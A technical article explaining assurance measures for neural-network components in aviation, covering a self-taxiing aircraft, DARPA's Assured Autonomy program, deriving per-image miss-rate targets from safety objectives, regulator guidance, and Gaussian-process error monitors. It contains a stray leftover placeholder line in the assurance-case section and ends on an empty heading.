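# Assurance measures for learning-enabled components at design time and at run time

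## What an assurance measure is

An assurance measure is a probability, or a probability distribution, that quantifies confidence that a system has a required property. Safety engineers have developed such measures for vehicles that use machine learning to steer or navigate. For an aircraft that taxies by itself, one such measure is the probability that it is within 2 meters of the runway centerline. Engineers compute some measures from tests, models and proofs before the system enters service, and onboard software recomputes others from sensor data while the system runs.

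Assurance measures are needed because of learning-enabled components (LECs), which are pieces of software, usually neural networks, whose behavior comes from training on data. Vanderbilt University's project page *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* explains that autonomous vehicles work in very uncertain environments, where it is hard to write a correct algorithm for every situation. Engineers therefore collect data and train a general-purpose component instead. The training data cannot cover every situation either, but people still need to know that the vehicle is safe.

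### The taxiing aircraft

The standard example in this literature is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway centerline. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), the camera is on the wing and points toward the nose. It sends each image, 360 by 200 pixels in three color channels, to a convolutional neural network (a kind suited to images) with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

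The network estimates cross-track error and heading error. Cross-track error is the distance between the nose wheel and the centerline, negative to the left and positive to the right. Heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller uses both estimates to steer, responding to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing.

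The network is the only learned part, and its parameters stay fixed after training. In this design the controller depends completely on the network's output, so if the aircraft is 2.5 m off the centerline and the network outputs 0.5 m, the controller corrects for only 0.5 m.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Developers usually test a network on labeled images held back from training. The score is an average over the conditions in which those images were collected, so it may no longer apply if the light, the weather or the state of the runway paint changes. A difference between operational data and training data is called distribution shift (or dataset shift).

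Asaadi and colleagues used a flight simulator to measure how bad this can get. They tested several versions of the taxiing network, each trained in different conditions, and checked whether the network's estimate put the aircraft on the correct side of a 2 m limit. One version had trained on clear mornings and clear afternoons. Under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, it almost always put the aircraft inside the limit, so it was right every time the aircraft was inside but only 1% of the time when the aircraft was outside.

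The same network caught 20% of the violations in clear weather at 11:45 am, in a test environment that its developers had not used. A second version, trained on clear and overcast afternoons, caught between 85% and 95% in three morning environments that were also new to it. So a shift from clear mornings to a slightly different clear morning hurt performance far more than the shift from afternoons to mornings, which looks larger to a person. These simulations cover one architecture and don't give a failure rate for real runways, but they show that a network used for taxiing can miss most violations in ordinary weather.

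One response is to test in every condition. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing by a program manager at the U.S. defense research agency DARPA, quotes the RAND Corporation's estimate that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

Engineers also narrow the question by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For the taxiing aircraft, an ODD might be "paved runways with a painted centerline, in daylight, under clear or overcast skies". An ODD gives only limited protection against distribution shift, because it describes the operator's intended conditions, which the training data may not cover. Overcast noon lies inside this ODD, for example, but the first network had never trained on it.

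The usual way to argue that a system is safe enough is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use. For the aircraft, the top claim might be that it follows the centerline safely. That claim rests on a second, that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centerline, which rests on a third, that the network's estimates are accurate. Test results support the third claim.

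Most assurance cases are static. Their authors finish them before deployment, under assumptions about the environment and about how the system will behave. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, spell out what follows from this: if someone has to revise the argument after the system has gone into operation, the argument was invalid from the start. DARPA_PLACEHOLDER

(The bracketed marker just above is a slip of mine and should be deleted; the section continues here.)

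*Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's program page, makes a similar point about assurance methods in general, which assume that a system does not learn or evolve after deployment. The taxiing network meets that condition because its parameters are fixed, but the static argument still fails at overcast noon. The argument relies on test results from clear afternoons and receives no camera data that could change its conclusion.

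According to panel notes from the Computing Research Association (2020), some autonomous systems may be impossible to verify as sufficiently safe. Such systems may need a framework that bounds their behavior at run time.

### Properties and measures

A dependability attribute is a broad quality that lets people rely on a system, such as reliability or safety. An assurance property is a statement or quantity that is tied to such an attribute and is precise enough to check. An assurance measure quantifies the confidence that the property holds, as a probability or a distribution.

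Asaadi, Denney and Pai apply these terms to the network in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019) and to the whole aircraft in their 2020 system paper. The two papers together give the following examples.

| Attribute | Assurance property | Assurance measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of the network | The estimate of cross-track error is accurate | Distribution of the error in that estimate |
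| Reliability of the aircraft | The aircraft stays within 2 m of the centerline | Probability that the true cross-track error is below 2 m in size |
| Safety of the aircraft | The aircraft does not veer off the side of the runway | Probability that the true cross-track error is below half the runway's width |

The 2 m limit is a performance objective for this aircraft type. The industrial partners obtained such objectives from professional pilots. The limit is stricter than the safety property, so an aircraft 3 m from the centerline misses the objective but may still have plenty of pavement on either side.

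Setting a bound on the error turns its distribution into a single probability, that of the error staying within the bound. For example, if the network's error on a certain image is normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m (invented numbers), the probability that the error is smaller than 1 m in either direction is about 96%. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.8 m and the mean stays the same, the probability drops to about 76%.

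Many of these calculations are Bayesian. They start with a prior, which is the probability distribution assigned to an unknown quantity, such as the aircraft's true position, before seeing new data. Bayes' theorem weights the prior by how probable the data would be given each possible value, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible interval, which gives "confidence" in an assurance case a definite meaning.

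Trust in the stated 95% depends on calibration. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Asaadi and colleagues checked the calibration of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that they used to predict the taxiing network's error. Under the conditions its training data came from, 68% of the actual errors fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted value, and 91% fell within two. For a normal distribution, those figures would be about 68% and 95%, so the model was close to calibrated but a little overconfident about large errors. The check covers only those conditions, and a model that is calibrated at noon may be poorly calibrated in fog.

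### An accurate network in an unsafe aircraft

The first measure in the table applies to a component and the other two apply to a system. A good value for the first does not guarantee good values for the others. Asaadi and colleagues state that the aircraft can violate the 2 m limit even when the network estimates cross-track error accurately.

In the simplest case, an aircraft is already 3 m from the centerline and the network correctly outputs 3 m. The component measure is excellent because the network has made no error, but the system property is false. Whether the aircraft gets back in time depends on the controller and on the aircraft's speed and inertia, none of which appear in the distribution of the network's error.

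How the errors vary from image to image matters too. Suppose the network is wrong by 0.5 m on every image. If the errors alternate between left and right, the steering corrections largely cancel. If they all point the same way, the controller brings the *estimated* offset to zero and holds the aircraft half a meter to one side. The average error size is the same in both cases. Asaadi and colleagues treat drift in the estimates over a sequence of images as a separate property, stability, and the response to abnormal inputs as another, robustness. They quantified only accuracy and left the link between the component's uncertainty and the probability of staying within the limit to later work.

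This gap also arises beyond this one aircraft. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a NASA student poster on autonomy for space missions, Lin and Logsdon (2026) warn against automatically extrapolating from evidence about a model to the full autonomous system.

A system measure therefore needs a model of the system over time. For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model that links the aircraft's true position at one moment to its position, the estimates and the steering a moment earlier.

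### Softmax scores and monitors

Neural networks that classify inputs already output numbers that look like probabilities. The taxiing network does not, because it estimates distances and angles, but a network that detects obstacles on the runway might. Its last step, the softmax function, raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 5 for "clear" and 1 for "obstacle" become 0.98 and 0.02.

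The two outputs add up to one for any image, even one that shows only fog, and the formula does not tie 0.98 to any observed frequency of being right. A score of 0.98 therefore does not mean 98% confidence that the runway is clear. Calibration on test data can partly fix this for inputs that resemble the test data, but a calibrated score still concerns the content of one image, not the property of the aircraft that needs assurance.

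Other techniques estimate a network's uncertainty more carefully. Bayesian neural networks put probability distributions on the parameters. Dropout can also be used to estimate uncertainty, by switching off random parts of the network over repeated runs and measuring how much the answer varies. Asaadi and colleagues regard both as possible additions to their method, but note that these techniques quantify uncertainty in the network's output and not directly in an assurance measure.

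A run-time monitor is software that checks or estimates a property while the system operates. A pass/fail monitor on the taxiing aircraft might raise an alarm when the latest position estimate exceeds the 2 m limit, so a wrong estimate can cause a false alarm or a missed one. An assurance measure expresses confidence in what is known about the position, so it falls when the estimate is uncertain, even if the estimate is within the limit.

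Asaadi and colleagues add that a measure can combine several sources, including monitors. Their own model uses a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. A measure can also predict future states, whereas monitors typically evaluate the current one, so an onboard contingency system can act on a falling probability before the aircraft exceeds its limit. They acknowledge, however, that an assurance measure computed in operation is itself a kind of monitor.

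### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

Much of this work, including both papers on the taxiing aircraft, had funding from Assured Autonomy, a program that DARPA announced on August 16, 2017. The program aimed for "continual assurance", which DARPA (2017) defines as assurance given provisionally at design time and then monitored, updated and evaluated in operation as the system and its environment change.

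Assurance is provisional. In Neema's briefing, analyzing a learning-enabled system before deployment yields conditional evidence, which counts only while stated assumptions hold. For example, a proof might establish that the aircraft stays within 2 m as long as the network's error stays below some bound. During operation, monitors check such assumptions and guards enforce safety constraints. A dynamic assurance case combines the evidence from before deployment with the checks during operation, so that the support for a claim can change when a condition fails. The briefing gave each of these three tasks its own technical area and reserved a fourth for test vehicles.

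Neema also gave targets for three phases and labeled them illustrative. Bidders were to propose their own similar metrics.

| Metric | Baseline in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of design-time analysis | 10+ dimensions, no LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs |
| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
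| Conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of baseline | 0.01 of baseline | 0.001 of baseline |

Dimensions here are the variables that describe the system's state, such as position and speed. Overhead is a share of the system's normal use of computing resources. The most ambitious figure is in the last row, where a factor of 0.001 would cut the number of physical trials engineers needed from tens of thousands to between 10 and 100.

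The first phase ended with demonstrations on real vehicles. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc., where Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked, tested their tools with Boeing in a simulator and on a small aircraft. During the live taxi test, the tools detected an obstacle and the aircraft steered around it. When the testers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the safety method stopped the aircraft until it could safely go on. DARPA's account does not give the number of trials, misses or false alarms. In the same account, Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

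DARPA appears to have published no final result against the 2017 targets. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, publications, workshops and a competition in neural network verification, but gives no figures. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's call for a later program, credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases, also without figures. It also describes a problem that the 2017 table had no row for. Monitoring and recovery keep the vehicle safe, but when a brittle network triggers the fallback too often, the vehicle cannot complete its mission.

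## Setting the performance a component must reach

The 2 m limit defines what the taxiing aircraft must do, but not how often it may fail. An assurance measure of 99% supports a safety claim only if someone has already decided that 99% is enough. In civil aviation, that decision starts from the consequences of a failure.

Engineers list the ways an aircraft function can fail and rate the worst credible effect of each. The more severe the effect, the lower the probability they allow. This upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, per flight hour or per operation, is called a quantitative safety objective. Under U.S. guidance for small airplanes, for example, a failure with only a minor effect, such as slightly more work for the crew, may have a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers then divide this allowance among the parts of the system that could cause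 the failure.

So far, only hardware has been assigned failure probabilities, because it breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Conventional software fails because of mistakes in its development, so aviation guidelines give it a development assurance level (DAL) instead. The level depends on how severe a failure would be and determines how rigorous the development process must be, with A the most demanding. This is not enough for a neural network, because even a rigorous process can produce a network that gives wrong answers for some inputs.

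### A warning system for No Entry signs

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a way to turn a safety objective into performance targets for a network. Its example is an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from Dmitriev and colleagues (2024).

While the aircraft taxies, a forward-facing camera films, and a convolutional neural network looks for No Entry signs in each image. A conventional rule then counts the detections in 12 consecutive images and confirms the sign if there are enough. Once the sign is confirmed, a controller alerts the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. The LEC in this analysis is the network, the image processing before it and the counting rule after it.

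The run is only 12 images long because the aircraft has little time to recognize the sign. Pai takes that number from Dmitriev and colleagues, along with a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 85 m. By a rough calculation, the aircraft covers 46 m before the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to recognize the sign, so the network would have to process about ten images per second to get through all 12.

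### From a safety objective to a miss rate

The derivation starts with a malfunction of the alert, which has an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The objective is this lenient because pilots look for the signs themselves and the system is only a backup.

Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram that lets engineers combine the probabilities of the failures that can lead to an unwanted event. An alert can malfunction because of the cockpit warning system, the controller, other hardware or the LEC. Pai allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the LEC misses, a tenth of what the objective allows over an average flight of four hours. An aircraft meets two of these signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving in effect makes it a limit per sign, so the LEC may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

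Putting a neural network in a fault tree is unusual, because the network always gives the same answer to the same image and so does not fail at random. Pai justifies it on the grounds that the images vary. Each possible image has some probability of occurring in use, and these probabilities form the operational profile. The network's failure probability is the total probability of the images it gets wrong.

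The next step links the budget for a sign to the miss rate for an image. Pai assumes that the network misses each image with the same probability *p* and that the misses are independent. The number of misses in 12 images then follows a binomial distribution. If the rule needs at least six detections, the LEC fails when there are seven or more misses:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7, 8, …, 12

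Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for eight to twelve misses gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total reaches that limit when *p* is about 0.124, so the network can miss almost one image in eight while the LEC misses only one sign in 5,000.

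The threshold of six is a design choice. A lower threshold tolerates a worse network, but fewer mistaken detections are then enough to set off a false alarm. Pai reads the permitted miss rate from a graph as about 0.087 with a threshold of seven and about 0.177 with a threshold of five. The formula gives slightly stricter limits of about 0.083 and 0.172. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution and arrived at a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 0.19. Under the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the allowed fraction.

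Pai's main targets are as follows.

| What the target applies to | Metric | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEC | Probability of failing to confirm a sign | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Counting rule | Detections needed to confirm a sign | At least 6 of 12 |
| Network in use | True miss rate per image (generalization error) | At most 0.124 |
| Network in testing | Measured miss rate per image | At most 0.1 |
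| Network in testing | Recall, the share of signs it detects | At least 0.9 |
| One run of 12 images | Share of images missed | At most 0.187 |

The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 is a safety margin. Developers cannot observe the true miss rate, so they estimate it from test images, which requires 26,393 independent samples under a worst-case formula in the paper.

The last target is harder to interpret. Pai calculates it as the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, (1.2 + 1.04) / 12. A run with three misses exceeds this target, although it takes seven misses to lose the alert. Even if a network met the 0.1 target exactly and its errors were independent, about 11% of its runs would have three or more misses. The last target may be useful as a warning sign, but using it as a strict limit on every run would reject acceptable networks.

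Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, that the data arrive uncorrupted, and that the image processing does no harm. The analysis covers only situations where a sign is present, so it sets no limit on false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Another assumption is that the operational profile stays the same. Suppose a network misses 2% of images in clear weather and 30% in rain (invented numbers). If 5% of the test images show rain, its measured miss rate is 3.4%, well below the limit of 12.4%. At an airport where it rains 40% of the time, the same network misses 13.2% of images, which exceeds the limit.

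The method does not yet cover the taxiing network from the previous section. That network estimates a distance, so engineers would first have to decide how large an error must be, and how long it must last, to count as a failure. Pai leaves such networks to future work.

### When one miss follows another

The weakest assumption is independence, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. The network's output depends only on the current image, so if something such as glare or a dirty lens makes it miss the sign in the first image, it will probably miss the sign in the second.

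The table below shows how much this matters. In every row, the network misses 10% of images and the counting rule requires six detections out of 12.

| How the misses occur | Signs missed | Compared with the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently in each image | 0.005% | A quarter |
| In all 12 images for 1% of signs, otherwise independently | 1% | 50 times |
| In all 12 images or in none (fully correlated) | 10% | 500 times |

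In the fully correlated case, the other 11 images add no information, so the miss rate for signs equals the miss rate for images. To stay within budget, the network could miss only 0.02% of images, a target 620 times stricter than 12.4%. The middle row, where the network works well on most signs and fails completely on a few, is closer to what one might expect on an airfield. Even there, the LEC misses 50 times as many signs as the budget allows, and a test that reports only the miss rate per image would not reveal this.

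Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the requirements remain valid because the binomial model is used only to define them. Developers must then verify the LEC with realistic, correlated images. Pai also says that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". This is true of the requirement on the whole LEC, which restates the objective, but not of the 10% miss rate alone, as the table shows. A safety argument therefore needs evidence about complete encounters with signs, and the per-image target is better used as an early check on whether a network is worth testing further.

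### Accuracy, mean average precision and harm

The scores developers usually report are even further from a hazard rate. Accuracy is the share of all images that a network classifies correctly, so it depends on the mix of images. If 1% of the images contain a sign, a network that never detects anything is 99% accurate and misses every sign. Pai avoids this problem by counting only images that contain a sign.

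Mean average precision is a standard score for networks that detect objects. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Developers average it over different levels of recall for each type of object, and then average the results over all types. The score is useful for comparing networks, but it covers many detection thresholds and the aircraft uses only one. It also combines misses with false alarms, and No Entry signs with any other objects the network can detect. Two networks with the same score can therefore miss very different numbers of No Entry signs.

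These scores also penalize errors that do no harm. The system can miss five of the 12 images and still alert the crew in time. Pai's own miss rate has a milder form of this problem, because it counts a detection as a miss if the box around the sign is in the wrong place, even though the crew may only need to know that a sign is ahead.

Even when the LEC misses a sign completely, the pilot may see it. Suppose pilots overlook one sign in 1,000 (again an invented number) and the LEC misses one in 5,000. If these failures are independent, both miss one sign in five million. But fog can hide a sign from both the pilot and the camera. If pilots also overlooked every sign that the LEC missed, the figure would be one in 5,000. So engineers can relax a network's target because of another barrier, but only as far as they can show that the two fail for different reasons.

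### What aviation bodies ask for

As of October 2026, the main aviation bodies want developers to measure a network's performance, but none treats a measured failure probability as sufficient for approval. They also ask how developers collected the data, trained the network and tested it in abnormal conditions.

The main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. A joint committee of two aviation standards organizations, SAE International (group G-34) and EUROCAE (group WG-114), is preparing it. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labeled data before deployment and do not change afterwards, and it will apply only up to DAL C. The self-taxiing aircraft's network steers without a pilot's check, so a safety assessment could plausibly give it a higher level, in which case its developers could not use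 the standard.

The committee describes its approach as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which would allow a target like Pai's. But it also says that a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which is closer to the traditional view that software has no failure rate. Pai expects future rules to require quantitative objectives for learned components, and reports that parts of this work have already informed the committee.

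In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page now lists a target of December 31, 2026. Related standards include ASTM F3269, on switching to a fallback, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in asking for quantitative evidence. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes EASA's guidance, published as "concept papers". Applicants must choose performance metrics and check them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. At first, EASA will accept only networks trained offline on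 labeled data, and none at level A or B.

EASA does not explain how to derive the required performance from a safety objective, and Pai presents the new method as a way to do this. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that evidence should have "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". It suggests that authorities ask whether a model works at "an appropriate level of performance", but leaves applicants to propose that level.

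EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that may operate with no person present, a category that could include the self-taxiing aircraft.

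The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual projects instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than numerical targets. The agency wants to use existing safety processes where it can, begin with less critical functions, and approve networks that stay fixed before considering ones that keep learning. When existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper.

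The FAA has approved an issue paper for a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say that the company described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, and submitted test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA therefore accepted measured performance as part of the evidence. Collins had deliberately chosen a DAL D function, in which the network only gives advice and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

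## Predicting a perception network's error with a Gaussian process

Performance targets like Pai's are averages over many images, so they don't show how large the network's error is on the image the camera has just taken. A taxiing network might be accurate to 20 cm along most of a runway but off by 2 m where the paint has worn away. In 2019, Asaadi and colleagues proposed an assurance measure for individual images. They train a second model to predict the network's error from the image and derive the measure from that prediction.

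The second model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a normal distribution over the network's error for each new image instead of a single number. The mean is the most likely error, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in that prediction. Fitting one distribution to all the network's past errors would be simpler, but every image would then get the same confidence.

### From an image to an error distribution

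Engineers first run the finished network on images for which they know the aircraft's true position. For each image, they subtract the true cross-track error from the network's estimate to get its error.

An image contains 216,000 numbers, far too many for a Gaussian process to work with directly, so Asaadi and colleagues instead use the outputs of the network's first fully connected layer. The network's convolutional layers pick out local patterns, such as edges and painted lines, and this layer combines patterns from the whole image. Its outputs, called features, describe the image compactly. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the description further by keeping only the directions in which the features vary most.

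Engineers next reduce the number of examples. They use *k*-means clustering to group examples with similar features, then select some from these groups. This keeps thousands of nearly identical images of one straight stretch from crowding out rarer scenes.

The Gaussian process then relies on the assumption that similar images lead to similar errors. Asaadi and colleagues express this with the squared exponential covariance function:

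k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the shortened features of two images. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity decreases with distance, and σ is the standard deviation that the model assigns to the error before it uses any examples. Software usually chooses the ℓ and σ that make the observed errors most probable.

Let *X* be the examples, *E* their errors and *X′* the new images. K(A, B) is the matrix of covariances between every item in A and every item in B. If the prior mean is zero, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior distribution of the new errors:

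mean = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

covariance = K(X′, X′) − K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, X′)

The mean is a weighted sum of the known errors. The covariance is the prior uncertainty minus the part the examples remove. The 2019 paper omits the factor K(X′, X) from the second formula, which must be a slip because the two terms would then have different dimensions. The version above is the standard one, which the course notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* reproduce from Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook.

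### A worked example

Suppose the only example is an image on which the network was wrong by 0.5 m, and σ is also 0.5 m (both numbers are invented). The table shows the prediction for new images at different distances from that image.

| Distance from the example | Predicted mean error | Standard deviation | Probability that the error is within 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (same image) | 0.50 m | 0 m | 100% |
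| Half a length scale | 0.44 m | 0.24 m | 99% |
| One length scale | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 96% |
| Three length scales | 0.01 m | 0.50 m | 95% |

In the third row, the upper limit of 1 m is (1 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower limit of −1 m is 3.25 below it. A normal distribution has about 96% of its probability between those points.

In the last row, at three length scales, the example has almost no influence on the prediction, yet the probability has fallen by only one percentage point. The standard deviation can never rise above σ, which engineers normally fit to errors from familiar conditions. If fog caused errors of 3 m, this model would still give a 95% probability that the error is within 1 m. The probability is therefore only meaningful for images that resemble the examples. For other images, the standard deviation is more informative, because a value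 close to σ means that the examples have contributed almost nothing to the prediction.

The result also depends on the bound. For the image in the third row, the probability that the error is within 0.5 m is only 67%. Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for the network, so they reported error distributions and did not judge whether the network was good enough.

### Correcting the network's estimate

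Subtracting the predicted mean error of 0.3 m from the network's estimate would give the remaining error a mean of zero and raise the probability that it is within 1 m from 96% to 99%. Asaadi and colleagues do not make this correction, but Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019) do in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*. They independently developed the idea of fitting a Gaussian process to a trained network's errors and tested it on 12 real-world data sets. On a set of 308 examples about yachts, the correction reduced the prediction error by roughly a third.

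Their version differs in two other ways. It compares the network's outputs as well as its inputs, so it can learn, for example, that large estimates tend to be too large. It also adds a noise term to the covariance of the examples. The formulas above have no such term, so they treat every known error as exact and assign zero uncertainty to the example images. Treating the error as exact makes sense for a single image, because the network always produces the same output for it. But after PCA, two different images can have almost the same features and quite different errors, and a model without noise will then be overconfident.

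Such a correction works only if the network's errors follow a pattern. For models that output probabilities, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a separate model can improve on the original model's own estimate of its loss if and only if the original is miscalibrated on some identifiable subgroup of inputs. By analogy, a large predicted mean for the taxiing network's error would point to a flaw that more training might remove.

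### The experiment

Asaadi and colleagues collected their images in a commercial flight simulator, at one airport where parts of the centerline were hard to see. They taxied the aircraft both with software controllers and by hand with a joystick. The simulator supplied the true position for each image.

The researchers trained the network only on images taken at noon in clear weather. They then ran it on 5,600 samples from clear and overcast noons and chose 600 of these to fit the Gaussian process. These 600 included examples of the network's errors under overcast skies, a condition absent from its training images.

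The calibration check used other images from the same two conditions. As expected for a normal distribution, 68% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, but 91% fell within two, compared with the expected 95% or so. Errors beyond two standard deviations were therefore almost twice as common as predicted. Safety targets depend on much rarer errors. A normal distribution puts only about 0.006% of errors beyond four standard deviations, and this experiment gives no reason to trust a figure that small.

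Those percentages are also averages over the whole test set. In one sequence of about 1,200 images taken at noon in clear weather, the predictions were good from roughly the 350th image onward. For the first 350, the predicted standard deviation was large, but some actual errors were still more than two standard deviations from the mean. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the 600 examples included too few images like these.

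### Variance as a run-time warning

Onboard software can compute the standard deviation for every image because the calculation doesn't require the true position. Asaadi and colleagues propose using it to monitor for distribution shift. They set a threshold two standard deviations above the average value for familiar conditions, and treat anything higher as a sign that neither the network nor the Gaussian process is trustworthy.

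They tried this on two conditions that were new to both models, fog at noon and clear weather at 6 pm. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger in both. The paper reports neither a detection rate nor the network's actual errors in these conditions. The experiment shows that the standard deviations grew when the images changed, but not that they grew most when the network was most wrong.

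False alarms could be a serious problem. If the values in familiar conditions are roughly normally distributed, about 2% of them exceed the threshold. At ten images per second, that is one alarm every four or five seconds, so a practical monitor would have to wait for several high values in a row before raising an alarm. Waiting would not prevent a false alarm in the first 350 images of the clear noon sequence, where the uncertainty stayed high for more than a quarter of the run. If the aircraft stopped whenever this happened, it would be stationary for much of a clear day.

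### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

The monitor can only respond to differences between images that the features preserve. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that very different images may have similar features, and that PCA may discard important features.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls the first of these problems feature collapse. A network trained only to estimate distance and heading need not preserve any other information about the scene. The features of an image unlike any in training can therefore lie close to those of familiar images, and the Gaussian process then assigns the image a small variance. PCA can make this worse because it keeps the directions in which the example images vary. If those images all show dry runways, PCA may drop the direction that distinguishes wet runways from dry ones.

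The 2021 paper's remedy is to constrain the network during training so that its features must change when the input changes. This gives up one of the main advantages of the 2019 method, that it works on an already trained network.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) calculates the largest possible error at a given distance from the training data, without using probabilities. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the true quantity can change as the input changes. The resulting bound keeps growing with distance, whereas the standard deviation of a Gaussian process levels off at σ. But the method needs a special network architecture, and the guarantee fails if the assumed limit is too low. Such a limit would probably be hard to establish for camera images of a runway. Conformal methods, another alternative, set error bounds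 from held-out examples without assuming a normal distribution.

### Cost and the choice of examples

An exact Gaussian process has to invert K(X, X), and the computation time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so twice as many examples take eight times as long. This is manageable for the 600 examples in the 2019 experiment but would be a problem for 100,000. High-dimensional features are also a problem because more dimensions require more examples to cover the space, and a new image is likely to be far from all of them. The variance is then high almost everywhere and no longer separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

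Approximations have since made it practical to use many more examples. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) compress the examples by *k*-means and use only the 50 nearest points for each prediction. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) reports training on four million examples with 18 input variables in about 72 seconds.

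Bergna and colleagues also prove that using fewer examples never lowers a Gaussian process's variance if its other settings stay the same. A poor selection of examples should therefore cause unnecessary alarms more often than missed ones, which fits the high uncertainty in the first 350 images. But the proof only compares one Gaussian process with another, so actual errors can still exceed what either predicts, and some errors in that sequence were larger than predicted.

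Their method models the network's internal activations instead of its errors, so it needs no images with known positions. But this also means its variance measures how unfamiliar an image is and has not been fitted to the size of the network's errors.

Computing is now less of an obstacle, so the harder problem is choosing which conditions the examples should cover. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for landings in very poor visibility, generates approaches at several airports with controlled changes in weather, visibility and objects that block the view. Engineers can then group the errors by condition and check whether an error model from one airport holds at another. The 2019 experiment could not test this because it used only one airport. According to the PASS paper, simulated data cannot replace validation on real flights.

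### Networks that predict their own error

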